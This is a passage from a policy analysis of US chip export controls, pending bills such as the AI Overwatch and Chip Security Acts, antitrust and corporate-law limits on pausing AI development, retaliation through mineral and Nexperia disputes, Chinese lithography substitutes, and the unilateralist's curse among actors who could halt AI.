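Congress had already begun trying to take back some of its power. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act eleven days after Trump approved H200 exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). His committee passed the bill 42 to 2 in January. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Senator Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill.

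The bill treats powerful chips somewhat like weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale of chips such as the H200 to China or another country of concern, and Congress could vote to block the sale. The administration would have to refuse all licences for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The January version also banned weaker chips that came onto the market after 1 January 2026 if they exceeded certain limits. This would have stopped Nvidia from designing another chip to fall just below the threshold for a ban, as it did with the H20.

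The notification procedure would restrain the president less than the ban. Congress has been able to vote against arms sales in this way for 50 years. Its members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, Khawam reports, but none has stopped one, because the president can veto them. Notification makes a sale public before it happens, and senior committee members often win changes in private before the formal review period begins. But only a ban written into law would keep an administration from loosening the rules when it wanted a trade deal.

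In July, senators included the Overwatch Act in a package of changes to the annual defence bill and cut the act's Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The package also contained the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. All three had the approvals they needed by 3 December, but none was law yet. Congress still had to publish and pass the final defence bill.

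The Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking that exported chips are still where they belong. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, read the text that a House committee passed in March and noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one of several options, alongside methods such as having chips report their location. The inspections would also be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. Rehman compares them with nuclear inspections, which can come at short notice. The department could still choose stricter methods than the bill requires.

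Neither tracking chips nor banning their sale stops a Chinese developer from renting them in another country, because the developer sends data to the data centre and receives results without any chip crossing a border. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals. It is not one of the three bills that passed the last stage, but negotiators added language on remote access to the Overwatch Act.

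### Megaspeed and the Senate inquiry

Support for these bills grew in November because of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought chips from Nvidia. American officials suspect it of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress is asking why the Commerce Department didn't act sooner.

The Commerce Department can restrict sales to a company by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019. A committee from several departments votes on additions, but Commerce chairs it and publishes the list. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in a television interview that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen". Lawmakers have criticised the administration for keeping dozens of other Chinese companies off the list.

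On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he missed a hearing on 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). At the 3 December hearing, Senator Andy Kim said the general counsel of Nvidia, the main company under the controls, had told Congress that Nvidia was able to shape export rules before the Commerce Department issued them, and had shared drafts with Chinese companies.

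Megaspeed's role is still only suspected, and the Senate inquiry has just begun. But the dispute is evidence against treating the United States government as a single actor. Several departments wanted the same thing and had a legal means of doing it, but couldn't do it while one department held back.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Both men work for companies that want more chips, and American developers complain of shortages too.

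Khawam's figures imply that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and the world was on course to add around 30 million H100-equivalents that year, so Chinese production would come to about 1.5% of the world's new AI compute. Export controls on chipmaking machines are one reason China's share is so low.

Chinese developers have other sources of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is between two-thirds and three and a half times the expected Chinese production for 2026. Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged at the Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China. Chinese companies also rent data centres abroad, and Reuters reported in November that they were looking for more before Congress could act. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat,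 says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026) that the Commerce Department authorised some of the sales that gave China access.

These sources determine the replacement fraction for the controls. Suppose Chinese developers would have bought 2 million H100-equivalents in a year and the controls stop every sale. If smugglers supply 500,000, foreign data centres rent them 400,000, and Chinese factories make 300,000 more than they would have without the controls, these sources replace 1.2 million of the 2 million. That is a replacement fraction of 60%, and it leaves the developers 800,000 short. Nobody knows the real figures, particularly for rented compute, but the controls can hurt developers a great deal even if smuggling is widespread. Few companies would pay smugglers if they could legally buy all the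 chips they wanted.

The effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to see. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

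A three-month gap alone can't show whether the controls have failed, because their effect is the difference between today's gap and the gap there would have been without them. If Chinese developers would have drawn level by now, the controls delayed them by three months. If they would have been three months ahead, the controls delayed them by six. If they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls made no difference to their best model.

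In Raschka's comparison, the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders, twice as far behind as Kimi, even though export controls don't keep chips from Amazon. A developer can trail for many reasons, including what research it chooses and how much it wants to spend, so China's gap might also have little to do with chips.

The controls may also have had large effects that the gap doesn't show. A follower can make up for some of its missing hardware by copying the leader. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms should be about a year behind. One that trails by only three months has made up much of the difference in some other way. But it still needs chips to run its model for customers, and copying does far less to reduce that need. A Chinese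 company could publish a model nearly as good as America's best but be unable to offer it to as many people or run as many copies of it to do research.

The export controls have probably left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have bought. This limits deployment in China more clearly than it limits the quality of China's best models. Estimates of how many months the controls added to China's lag are guesses. The rules changed so often after April 2025, and smuggling is so poorly measured, that no sudden change in chip supply allows a clean comparison of Chinese progress before and after it.

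### Slowing a rival and slowing the field

Even a perfect export control would do little to slow AI as a whole. TSMC's production lines are full, so if Nvidia can't sell a chip to Alibaba, it can sell it to Microsoft, and the world has the same number of chips as before. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, other customers took Huawei's place.

The January 2026 rule would have allowed exports of 900,000 chips to China, tripling the supply that China could expect from its own factories. If American companies got those chips instead, the world stock of around 50 million would grow by about 2%, which is a week's growth at the current rate. Export controls can therefore do great damage to China while helping the United States only slightly.

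Some members of Congress want this result. The Gain AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. The January version of the Overwatch Act would also have made it easier for trusted American cloud companies to install advanced chips in friendly countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Khawam points out that American AI developers also compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

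Slowing a rival might indirectly slow the whole field, because a leader that is far ahead can take more care and still stay ahead. But the export rules don't require American developers to use their lead this way, and they could use it to get further ahead. To slow the field, the United States would have to restrain its own companies.

### Powers over American companies

Export law only marginally restricts what American companies do at home. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Restrictions on foreigners can also affect Americans when a company can't easily tell which users are foreign. After the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two finished models, the company disabled both models for everyone, but the order did not stop it from training new ones.

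The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill military orders first and direct scarce materials to those orders. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs. But Congress wrote the law to increase the supply of what the military needs, so a president who used it to stop AI companies from training models could expect them to sue.

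The Supreme Court has limited what a president can do to private industry without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. The steel companies sued, and within two months the court ruled that Truman lacked the power to do this because Congress had not given it to him. A president would probably need a clearer law than any now in force to order every frontier developer to stop training.

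Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The law would apply to Google and Meta as well as to developers that rent computing power, and the government would know where most of the machines are.

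The difficulty is deciding what to ban. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026) argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. Supporters of a pause might not mind, but a law that suddenly forbids widely used products will have more opponents. Casar has since made a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

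A narrower ban would be easier to defend but harder to enforce, because a cloud provider may struggle to distinguish a thousand copies of a model looking for better training methods from a thousand copies fixing a bank's software. Inspectors would need access to the developer's code and records, and AI already writes a large share of that code.

Neither ban was law in December. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech early that month (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026). Control of Congress changes hands in January (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026), but a ban would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

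### The request to pause cryptography research

The government can also simply ask companies to pause research. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, as Digg (December 2026) relayed in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. It reportedly wanted only a small team to do any further work, in coordination with the agency. Both companies had already told the government about weaknesses their research had found.

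OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause and did not publicly agree to stop looking for more weaknesses. They said the weaknesses already found posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

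An order would have been on weaker legal ground than an export control. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that cryptographic source code was speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it violated the Constitution. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, so the ruling set no precedent. Any ban on mathematical research would still face the same argument.

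Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, opposes slowing the research at all. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. This is the replacement argument, and it is stronger here than for lithography machines because a rival who wants to find the same weakness needs a good enough model and some computing time, rather than a factory that takes years to build.

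Goldwasser's argument still allows for a short delay. If downloadable models are three to seven months behind the best American models, a weakness that only the American models can find might stay unknown to others for about that long. People could use that time to replace the weak codes, unless a pause also stopped the researchers who were trying to work out which codes needed replacing.

The request was narrow, and its purpose may have been secrecy more than caution about AI, since a spy agency has good reason to want to learn about new ways of breaking codes before anyone else. It is still a rare case of the American government reportedly asking the country's leading developers to hold back on something they were already good at, despite the competition with China.

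### Whether restraint would hand over the lead

Opponents of any domestic limit reply that if the United States stops, China will take the lead. On Raschka's figures, they are right that the lead is short. If American developers stopped improving their models today and Chinese developers kept up their current pace, Chinese models would match the best public American ones in about three months. The real lead may be somewhat longer, since American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A pause of a few weeks, like OpenAI's in 2026, would be much shorter than the lead, but a pause of a year would be longer.

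Chinese developers might also slow down if they had no American developers to follow. They could no longer copy new American methods or train on the answers of better American models, and would have to make each advance themselves with far fewer chips. The three months are therefore closer to a minimum.

An American halt could put a Chinese company in first place within months and still leave the world with much less AI development for years, because the lost computing power would take much longer to replace. About 72% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is 36 million. At 450,000 a year, Chinese factories would need 80 years to make that many. If they multiplied their output by 2.5 every year, they would need a little over five years.

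This works only if the idle or unsold American chips don't go to someone else. TSMC would still be making tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, and Nvidia would want to sell them. The outcome depends on both policies together:

| | Chip exports open | Chip exports closed |
|---|---|---|
| **American developers free** | AI grows quickly in both countries | China slows, while the United States continues at full speed or slightly faster |
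| **American developers restrained** | Foreign developers buy the chips and take over much of the work | The whole field slows, though foreign developers may take the lead |

Export controls alone mostly shift chips from other countries to the United States, while restricting American developers without export controls would mostly shift them abroad. Doing both would keep the replacement fraction low, because the government would also stop foreign buyers from getting the chips that American developers no longer used.

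Closing exports to China would not be enough to slow AI. American companies already run data centres abroad, and a developer facing a ban at home could try to train its next model in the Persian Gulf or Europe, on chips made in Taiwan. The government would also have to control advanced chips going to friendly countries, through something like the diffusion rule's worldwide licensing. The government had that rule in place in 2025 but stopped enforcing it in the month when most companies were due to comply.

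A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if total development fell by half. The new leading developer might be less careful than the one it replaced, and an army might care more about having the best model than about how many good ones exist. The claim that restraint only gives the lead to another country leaves out the fall in total development, but someone who fears a Chinese lead more than fast AI has a consistent reason to reject restraint.

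## Why an actor with a chokepoint may not use it, or should not use it alone

ASML, TSMC and the governments that license their exports could each slow AI, but none has set out to. The companies would lose money, and the governments would face retaliation. An actor willing to accept these consequences might still hesitate, because a halt would give customers a reason to build their own machines, and because it is hard to justify one company or country deciding for everyone.

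### What directors may do

AI is driving sales growth at ASML and TSMC. Managers who held AI back would cut off their own company's growth, and shareholders could sue or replace them.

A shareholder lawsuit against a chipmaker for slowing AI would be harder to win than people often assume. Under the business judgment rule, American courts don't overrule directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in a decision and honestly believed it served the company. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit against Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs, who refused to install lights for night games. The shareholder who sued said Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood, and about keeping baseball a daytime sport, than about ticket sales. The judges answered that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the team too. A chipmaker's board could similarly defend building fewer factories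 on the grounds that an AI catastrophe would reduce chip sales.

Directors have less protection if they admit they aren't trying to benefit shareholders at all. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, who had tried to limit the power of a minority shareholder, eBay, to preserve the site's community spirit. The judge would not accept that a for-profit company could openly adopt a policy of forgoing profit. Nvidia is a Delaware company, so its board could probably justify a pause as a way to avoid ruinous lawsuits, but not as a sacrifice for humanity.

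Dutch law gives ASML's directors more discretion. They have to serve the company and its business as a whole, including employees and customers, and may turn down shareholders who want quick profits. But they also have a duty to the company's lasting success, which would be hard to reconcile with closing its main business. Shareholders could ask the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, to investigate the directors and suspend them, as it suspended Nexperia's chief executive in October 2025.

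Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest legal permission to stop. Both are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But both have close rivals, which makes them among the easiest companies to replace.

Shareholders can vote out directors without having a legal case against them. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of those at its parent company, so other investors could not remove them for spending less on data centres. The heads of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have no such protection.

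Even a board with full legal authority can be forced to back down by staff and investors who depend on the company's growth. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which owed investors no duty to make money, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not tried to halt research, so the case is indirect evidence. But a board that ordered a long halt would face the same staff and investors, with more of their money at stake.

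The profit motive is a strong reason to doubt that a company would close its main business, but a weaker one to rule out smaller steps. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 at some cost, and a board can approve a cautious factory budget without mentioning AI risk.

### The September lawsuit

Companies that hold back together take a much greater legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which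 gives paying customers less for their money. They want to represent every paid subscriber in the country.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The signatories asked the government to support a global effort, which is very different from making a private deal. Three executives publicly agreeing with a fourth's essay is also weak evidence of a binding promise. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

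If a court did find an agreement, the companies could have to pay three times the damage they caused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of antitrust law.

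Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and, if one model fails, all the developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a contract with each other. Having each developer sign separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Inspections and penalties would make the pause more trustworthy, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

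Felstead thinks a pause by a single developer would achieve little, and Anthropic has said it would mainly change which company is in front. Developers are free to pause alone, but the joint pause they consider useful may be illegal. ASML would not need an agreement with anyone, because no other company would make up for the EUV machines it stopped selling.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's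 Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department answer companies' questions about specific plans in advance, which it can already do through business review letters. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A bipartisan bill described by Just Security would protect cooperation on security risks, such as rivals' attempts to copy a model by training on its answers. Sharing warnings about such risks is much easier to defend than agreeing to build less.

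### A dominant company acting alone

A company that stops by itself avoids the American ban on anticompetitive agreements, but if it is dominant it must follow other rules, which are lenient in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission advises that even a monopolist may generally choose its business partners. Courts are more likely to intervene when a refusal to deal helps the monopolist keep its monopoly or extend it to another market. In a case from the 1950s, the Supreme Court ruled against a town's only newspaper for turning away advertisers who also bought time on a local radio station. ASML would take a similar risk if it refused to supply chipmakers that bought from a competitor. Stopping sales to everyone would probably carry less of this risk, because it would encourage competitors to enter the market.

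European law is stricter. *Article 102* (2016), the EU treaty clause on dominant companies, lists "limiting production, markets or technical development" as an example of abuse when this harms consumers. A company can break this rule by acting alone, and a halt to EUV sales would limit both production and technical development.

On 3 September 2026, the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on dominant companies that shut out competitors, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. Under the guidelines, dominant companies have a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, and officials need not prove intent (European Commission, 2026). A general halt by ASML would fit the guidelines poorly, because ASML has no competitor in EUV to shut out. But the guidelines cover only part of what the treaty forbids.

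ASML might not be able to rely on safety as a defence either. In 1991 an EU court heard the case of Hilti, a nail gun manufacturer that had made it difficult for customers to use other companies' nails and said those nails were dangerous. The judges answered that public authorities enforce safety laws and that a dominant company should not do so itself.

Withholding spare parts would be even riskier. Under the Commission's guidelines, competition between machine makers can keep each from abusing its power over parts, but only if customers can compare lifetime costs and switch to another maker within a reasonable time. Chipmakers can't switch because no other company makes EUV machines.

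Acting alone removes most of the antitrust risk in the United States, but not in Europe, where the most important monopolist is based. A law or government order would be a much better defence in both places. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal duty to stop are plainly not conspiring.

A developer that pauses in the hope that others will copy it needs its rivals to know about the pause, and it helps if they respond. But the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit cite such public statements and responses as evidence of an agreement. In Europe, companies can jointly hold a dominant position just by watching and following one another, although the Commission says it has rarely brought cases on this basis.

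### China's minerals

Governments can overrule some of these laws, but other governments can retaliate against them. China's export controls on minerals are the best recent example of a state using a chokepoint against a stronger rival. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, in August 2023. The dispute then grew:

| Date | China | United States |
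|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Had restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 companies the day before |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | Had announced large new tariffs two days before |
| May to July 2025 | Agrees to speed up licences | Cuts tariffs, restricts chip design software and then lifts the restriction, and allows Nvidia's H20 to be sold again |
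| October 2025 | Extends its rules to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths | Threatens a further 100% tariff |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October rules and the December 2024 ban for about a year | Halves one tariff and suspends a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries for a year |

The ban on gallium and germanium had little visible effect on AI. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, when the ban was in force. But the ban was a poor test, because it applied to the United States, while most AI chips come from Taiwan. Traders also found ways around it. American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after the ban, and Reuters traced some of the supply back to China.

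The rare earth licences worked much better. Rare earths go into the magnets in car motors, missiles and disk drives, and many manufacturers had only weeks of stock. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said in July that the government had put the H20 chip into the trade deal "with the magnets". David Sacks gave other reasons for the sale, so the magnets may not have been decisive, but China had used its chokepoint in rare earths to loosen American control of chips.

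China met the three conditions for leverage that the Netherlands did not. American companies could not quickly replace its magnets, a shortage hurt car factories more than the lost sales hurt China, and China could withstand tariffs that would have ruined a smaller country. China's demands were also modest. Washington could suspend a rule or let Nvidia sell a weakened chip without giving up much, and it kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips. A government that wanted the United States to stop developing AI would be asking for far more.

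The success also encouraged other countries to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In October the United States and Australia agreed on a package of mineral projects that included a gallium refinery producing 100 tonnes a year. Akimitsu found that, for minerals with known reserves, concentration is lowest in the deposits and highest in refining. Gallium has no deposits of its own and is recovered in trace amounts from aluminium ore. Countries can build refineries, so China's position depends more on past investment than on geology.

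### Nexperia

China used a similar tactic against the Netherlands. Nexperia's European factories make simple chips that cost a few cents each, and the company sent about 70% of them to its factory in Dongguan, China, for packaging. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions, saying it feared the Chinese owner would move technology and production out of Europe. American officials had already told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted to stay off the American blacklist.

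Four days after the Dutch order, China banned exports from the Dongguan factory. Cars contain hundreds of such chips, and carmakers can't swap in another company's part without testing it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and the German parts maker Bosch shortened working hours at one plant. China began allowing exports again in early November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

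The Dutch government had legal authority over the headquarters, but China controlled the factory that finished the chips. China did better, at least in the short run. The dispute between the two halves of the company continued after the order ended, so China did not get everything it wanted either.

For a Dutch government thinking of halting EUV exports, the main lesson is that retaliation can hit another industry. Carmakers had nothing to do with the dispute over Nexperia's management, but they could pressure governments across Europe. The United States could retaliate in a similar way with tariffs or finance. One official told Dylan that in a cycle of "tit for tat, it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

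Companies face retaliation from their own governments too. Early in 2026 Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on the American military's use of its models, but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government blacklisted the company and Anthropic sued, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*. Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier, so it was not exploiting the military's dependence on its models.

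The risk of retaliation is a much stronger objection to using a chokepoint for some actors than for others. The Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection, and neither could keep up a long economic fight with it. China's success in such a fight suggests that a large economy can. The United States has the least to fear, especially if it limits its own developers, since other countries would have little reason to punish it for that.

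### Chinese substitutes

Every use of a chokepoint gives others a reason to develop a substitute. China has worked hardest on a substitute for ASML's lithography machines, whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) models it has been unable to buy since 2019. In June 2025, Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* still described the Chinese foundry SMIC's 5-nanometre circuits as a claim. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, provided firmer evidence that December. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese lithography machines comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times and Reuters.

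| Development | Date of report | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC makes a Huawei phone processor that comes close to 5-nanometre chips but is less dense than TSMC's | December 2025 | High, because TechInsights examined the chip |
| SMIC tests a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine | September 2025 | Medium, from unnamed sources |
| A prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen produces light but no working chips | December 2025 | Medium, from unnamed sources |
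| The prototype makes working chips by 2028 (official target) or 2030 (people close to the project) | December 2025 | Low, because both dates are forecasts |

According to Reuters, former ASML engineers helped build the Shenzhen prototype, which fills almost a whole factory floor. Its builders had particular trouble matching the precision of Zeiss's mirrors. If the project's dates hold, the first working chips will be about two to four years away at the end of 2026, and mass production would take longer. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not reach the market until 2019. China may be faster because it knows the method works and can study old ASML machines.

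Chinese chipmakers' spending in 2026 is good evidence that they don't yet have an adequate substitute even for DUV machines. ASML expects about a fifth of its sales this year, roughly €9 billion, to come from China, even though Beijing has pressed chipmakers to buy Chinese tools wherever they can. The MATCH Act would make little sense if Chinese factories could manage without foreign machines and servicing.

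China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines is only partly an argument against using a chokepoint, because China is already trying about as hard as it can and a further restriction would not add much to its motivation. Clingendael reports an argument for easing European export limits instead, which would let ASML take sales from its state-supported Chinese competitors. That might slow China's development of its own machines, but it would give China better machines in the meantime.

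A halt that also covered ASML's customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would encourage far more work on substitutes, because those countries have so far had little reason to replace ASML. Two start-ups are already doing early work. In December 2025 the American government agreed to invest up to $150 million in one of them, xLight, which is developing a new light source for lithography. The other, Substrate, said in October 2025 that it could print very fine patterns with X-rays, but it had not yet made commercial chips. Either could attract far more money if ASML closed.

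Suppose a rival to ASML's machines would take ten years to develop at today's pace, but six if ASML stopped selling. A halt now would last at most six years before the rival arrived. If ASML waited five years, the rival would be half finished, and a halt would then last at most three. Because waiting also shortens the halt, the fear of speeding up substitutes is a reason to hold back only if a better occasion is likely to come soon. Ansari makes a similar point about controls built into chips, which may not be ready until about the time chipmaking stops being concentrated enough for them to work.

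### Designing out American parts

The United States has a similar problem, because allies may design products without American parts to escape its export controls, as some of Dylan's interviewees feared. This happened with commercial satellites after Congress put them under the same export rules as weapons in 1999. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Some of the satellites turned out to contain such parts. Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013.

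Redesigning a lithography machine to avoid American technology would be much harder. Besides the light source from San Diego, ASML relies on inspection tools from San Jose and a large research centre in Connecticut. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Even if ASML replaced every American part, the foreign direct product rule might still apply to its machines.

American leverage over ASML will therefore probably last for years, even if Washington uses it often. The United States is more likely to lose leverage over simpler products, or over new designs whose engineers can choose other suppliers from the start. That risk is a reason to limit how often it invokes these rules, but a weak reason never to use them.

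### The unilateralist's curse

The remaining objection is that an actor who decides alone to halt AI may be wrong to do so, even if the halt would be legal, inexpensive and effective. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Each could publish the discovery, which might help research or help a terrorist. If one scientist favors publishing, the discovery comes out even if most of the group think that is a mistake. Whoever is most optimistic about acting therefore decides for everyone, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong.

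When several actors each hold a chokepoint, the risk that one of them wrongly stops AI grows with their number. Suppose stopping AI would be a mistake, any of five actors could do it alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a wrongful stop is 41%. With ten actors, it would be 65%.

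The chance of a wrongful stop is lower if the actors tend to make the same mistakes, as five actors who read the same studies and consult the same experts often will. If they always did, the chance would be only 10%. It is also lower if other people can reverse the decision. If courts, shareholders or governments undid half of all wrongful stops before they did much harm, the 41% would become 23%. The curse is most worrying for actions that nobody can undo, but several of the actors in AI's supply chain are easy to overrule, and a short halt to lithography machines would do little harm in its first months.

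Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that people in this position talk to one another, give extra weight to the fact that others have chosen not to act, or defer to the group. One way to defer is to require several actors to agree. The cost is that the group may also fail to stop when it should. Suppose each actor has a 40% chance of recognising a real need to stop:

| Actors needed for a stop | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of a stop when one is needed |
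|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 92% |
| Any two of five | 8% | 66% |
| Any three of five | 1% | 32% |

Requiring a second actor removes most wrongful stops and keeps most useful ones. The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks unchecked AI would be fatal may still prefer the first row. Two governments could legally adopt the two-actor rule, but companies that did so would be agreeing to limit output, which American antitrust law forbids.

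The curse also applies to building a dangerous system, because any of several developers can do it alone, and the one most confident that its system is safe will go first. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Some agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 41%. An actor that can stop all five can guard against that error, though it may also make errors of its own.

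### Waiting for someone else

Actors who all recognise the danger may still do nothing, because each would rather someone else paid for the halt. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If one actor's sacrifice would benefit everyone in the group, and all decide at the same time without consulting, then in the game's symmetric solution:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

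Here n is the number of actors (at least two), c is the cost to anyone who acts, and b is the benefit each receives if someone does. If c is half of b, a lone actor would always act, since it gains more than it loses. The chance that no one acts is 25% with two actors and 42% with five, because each of the five acts only about 16% of the time.

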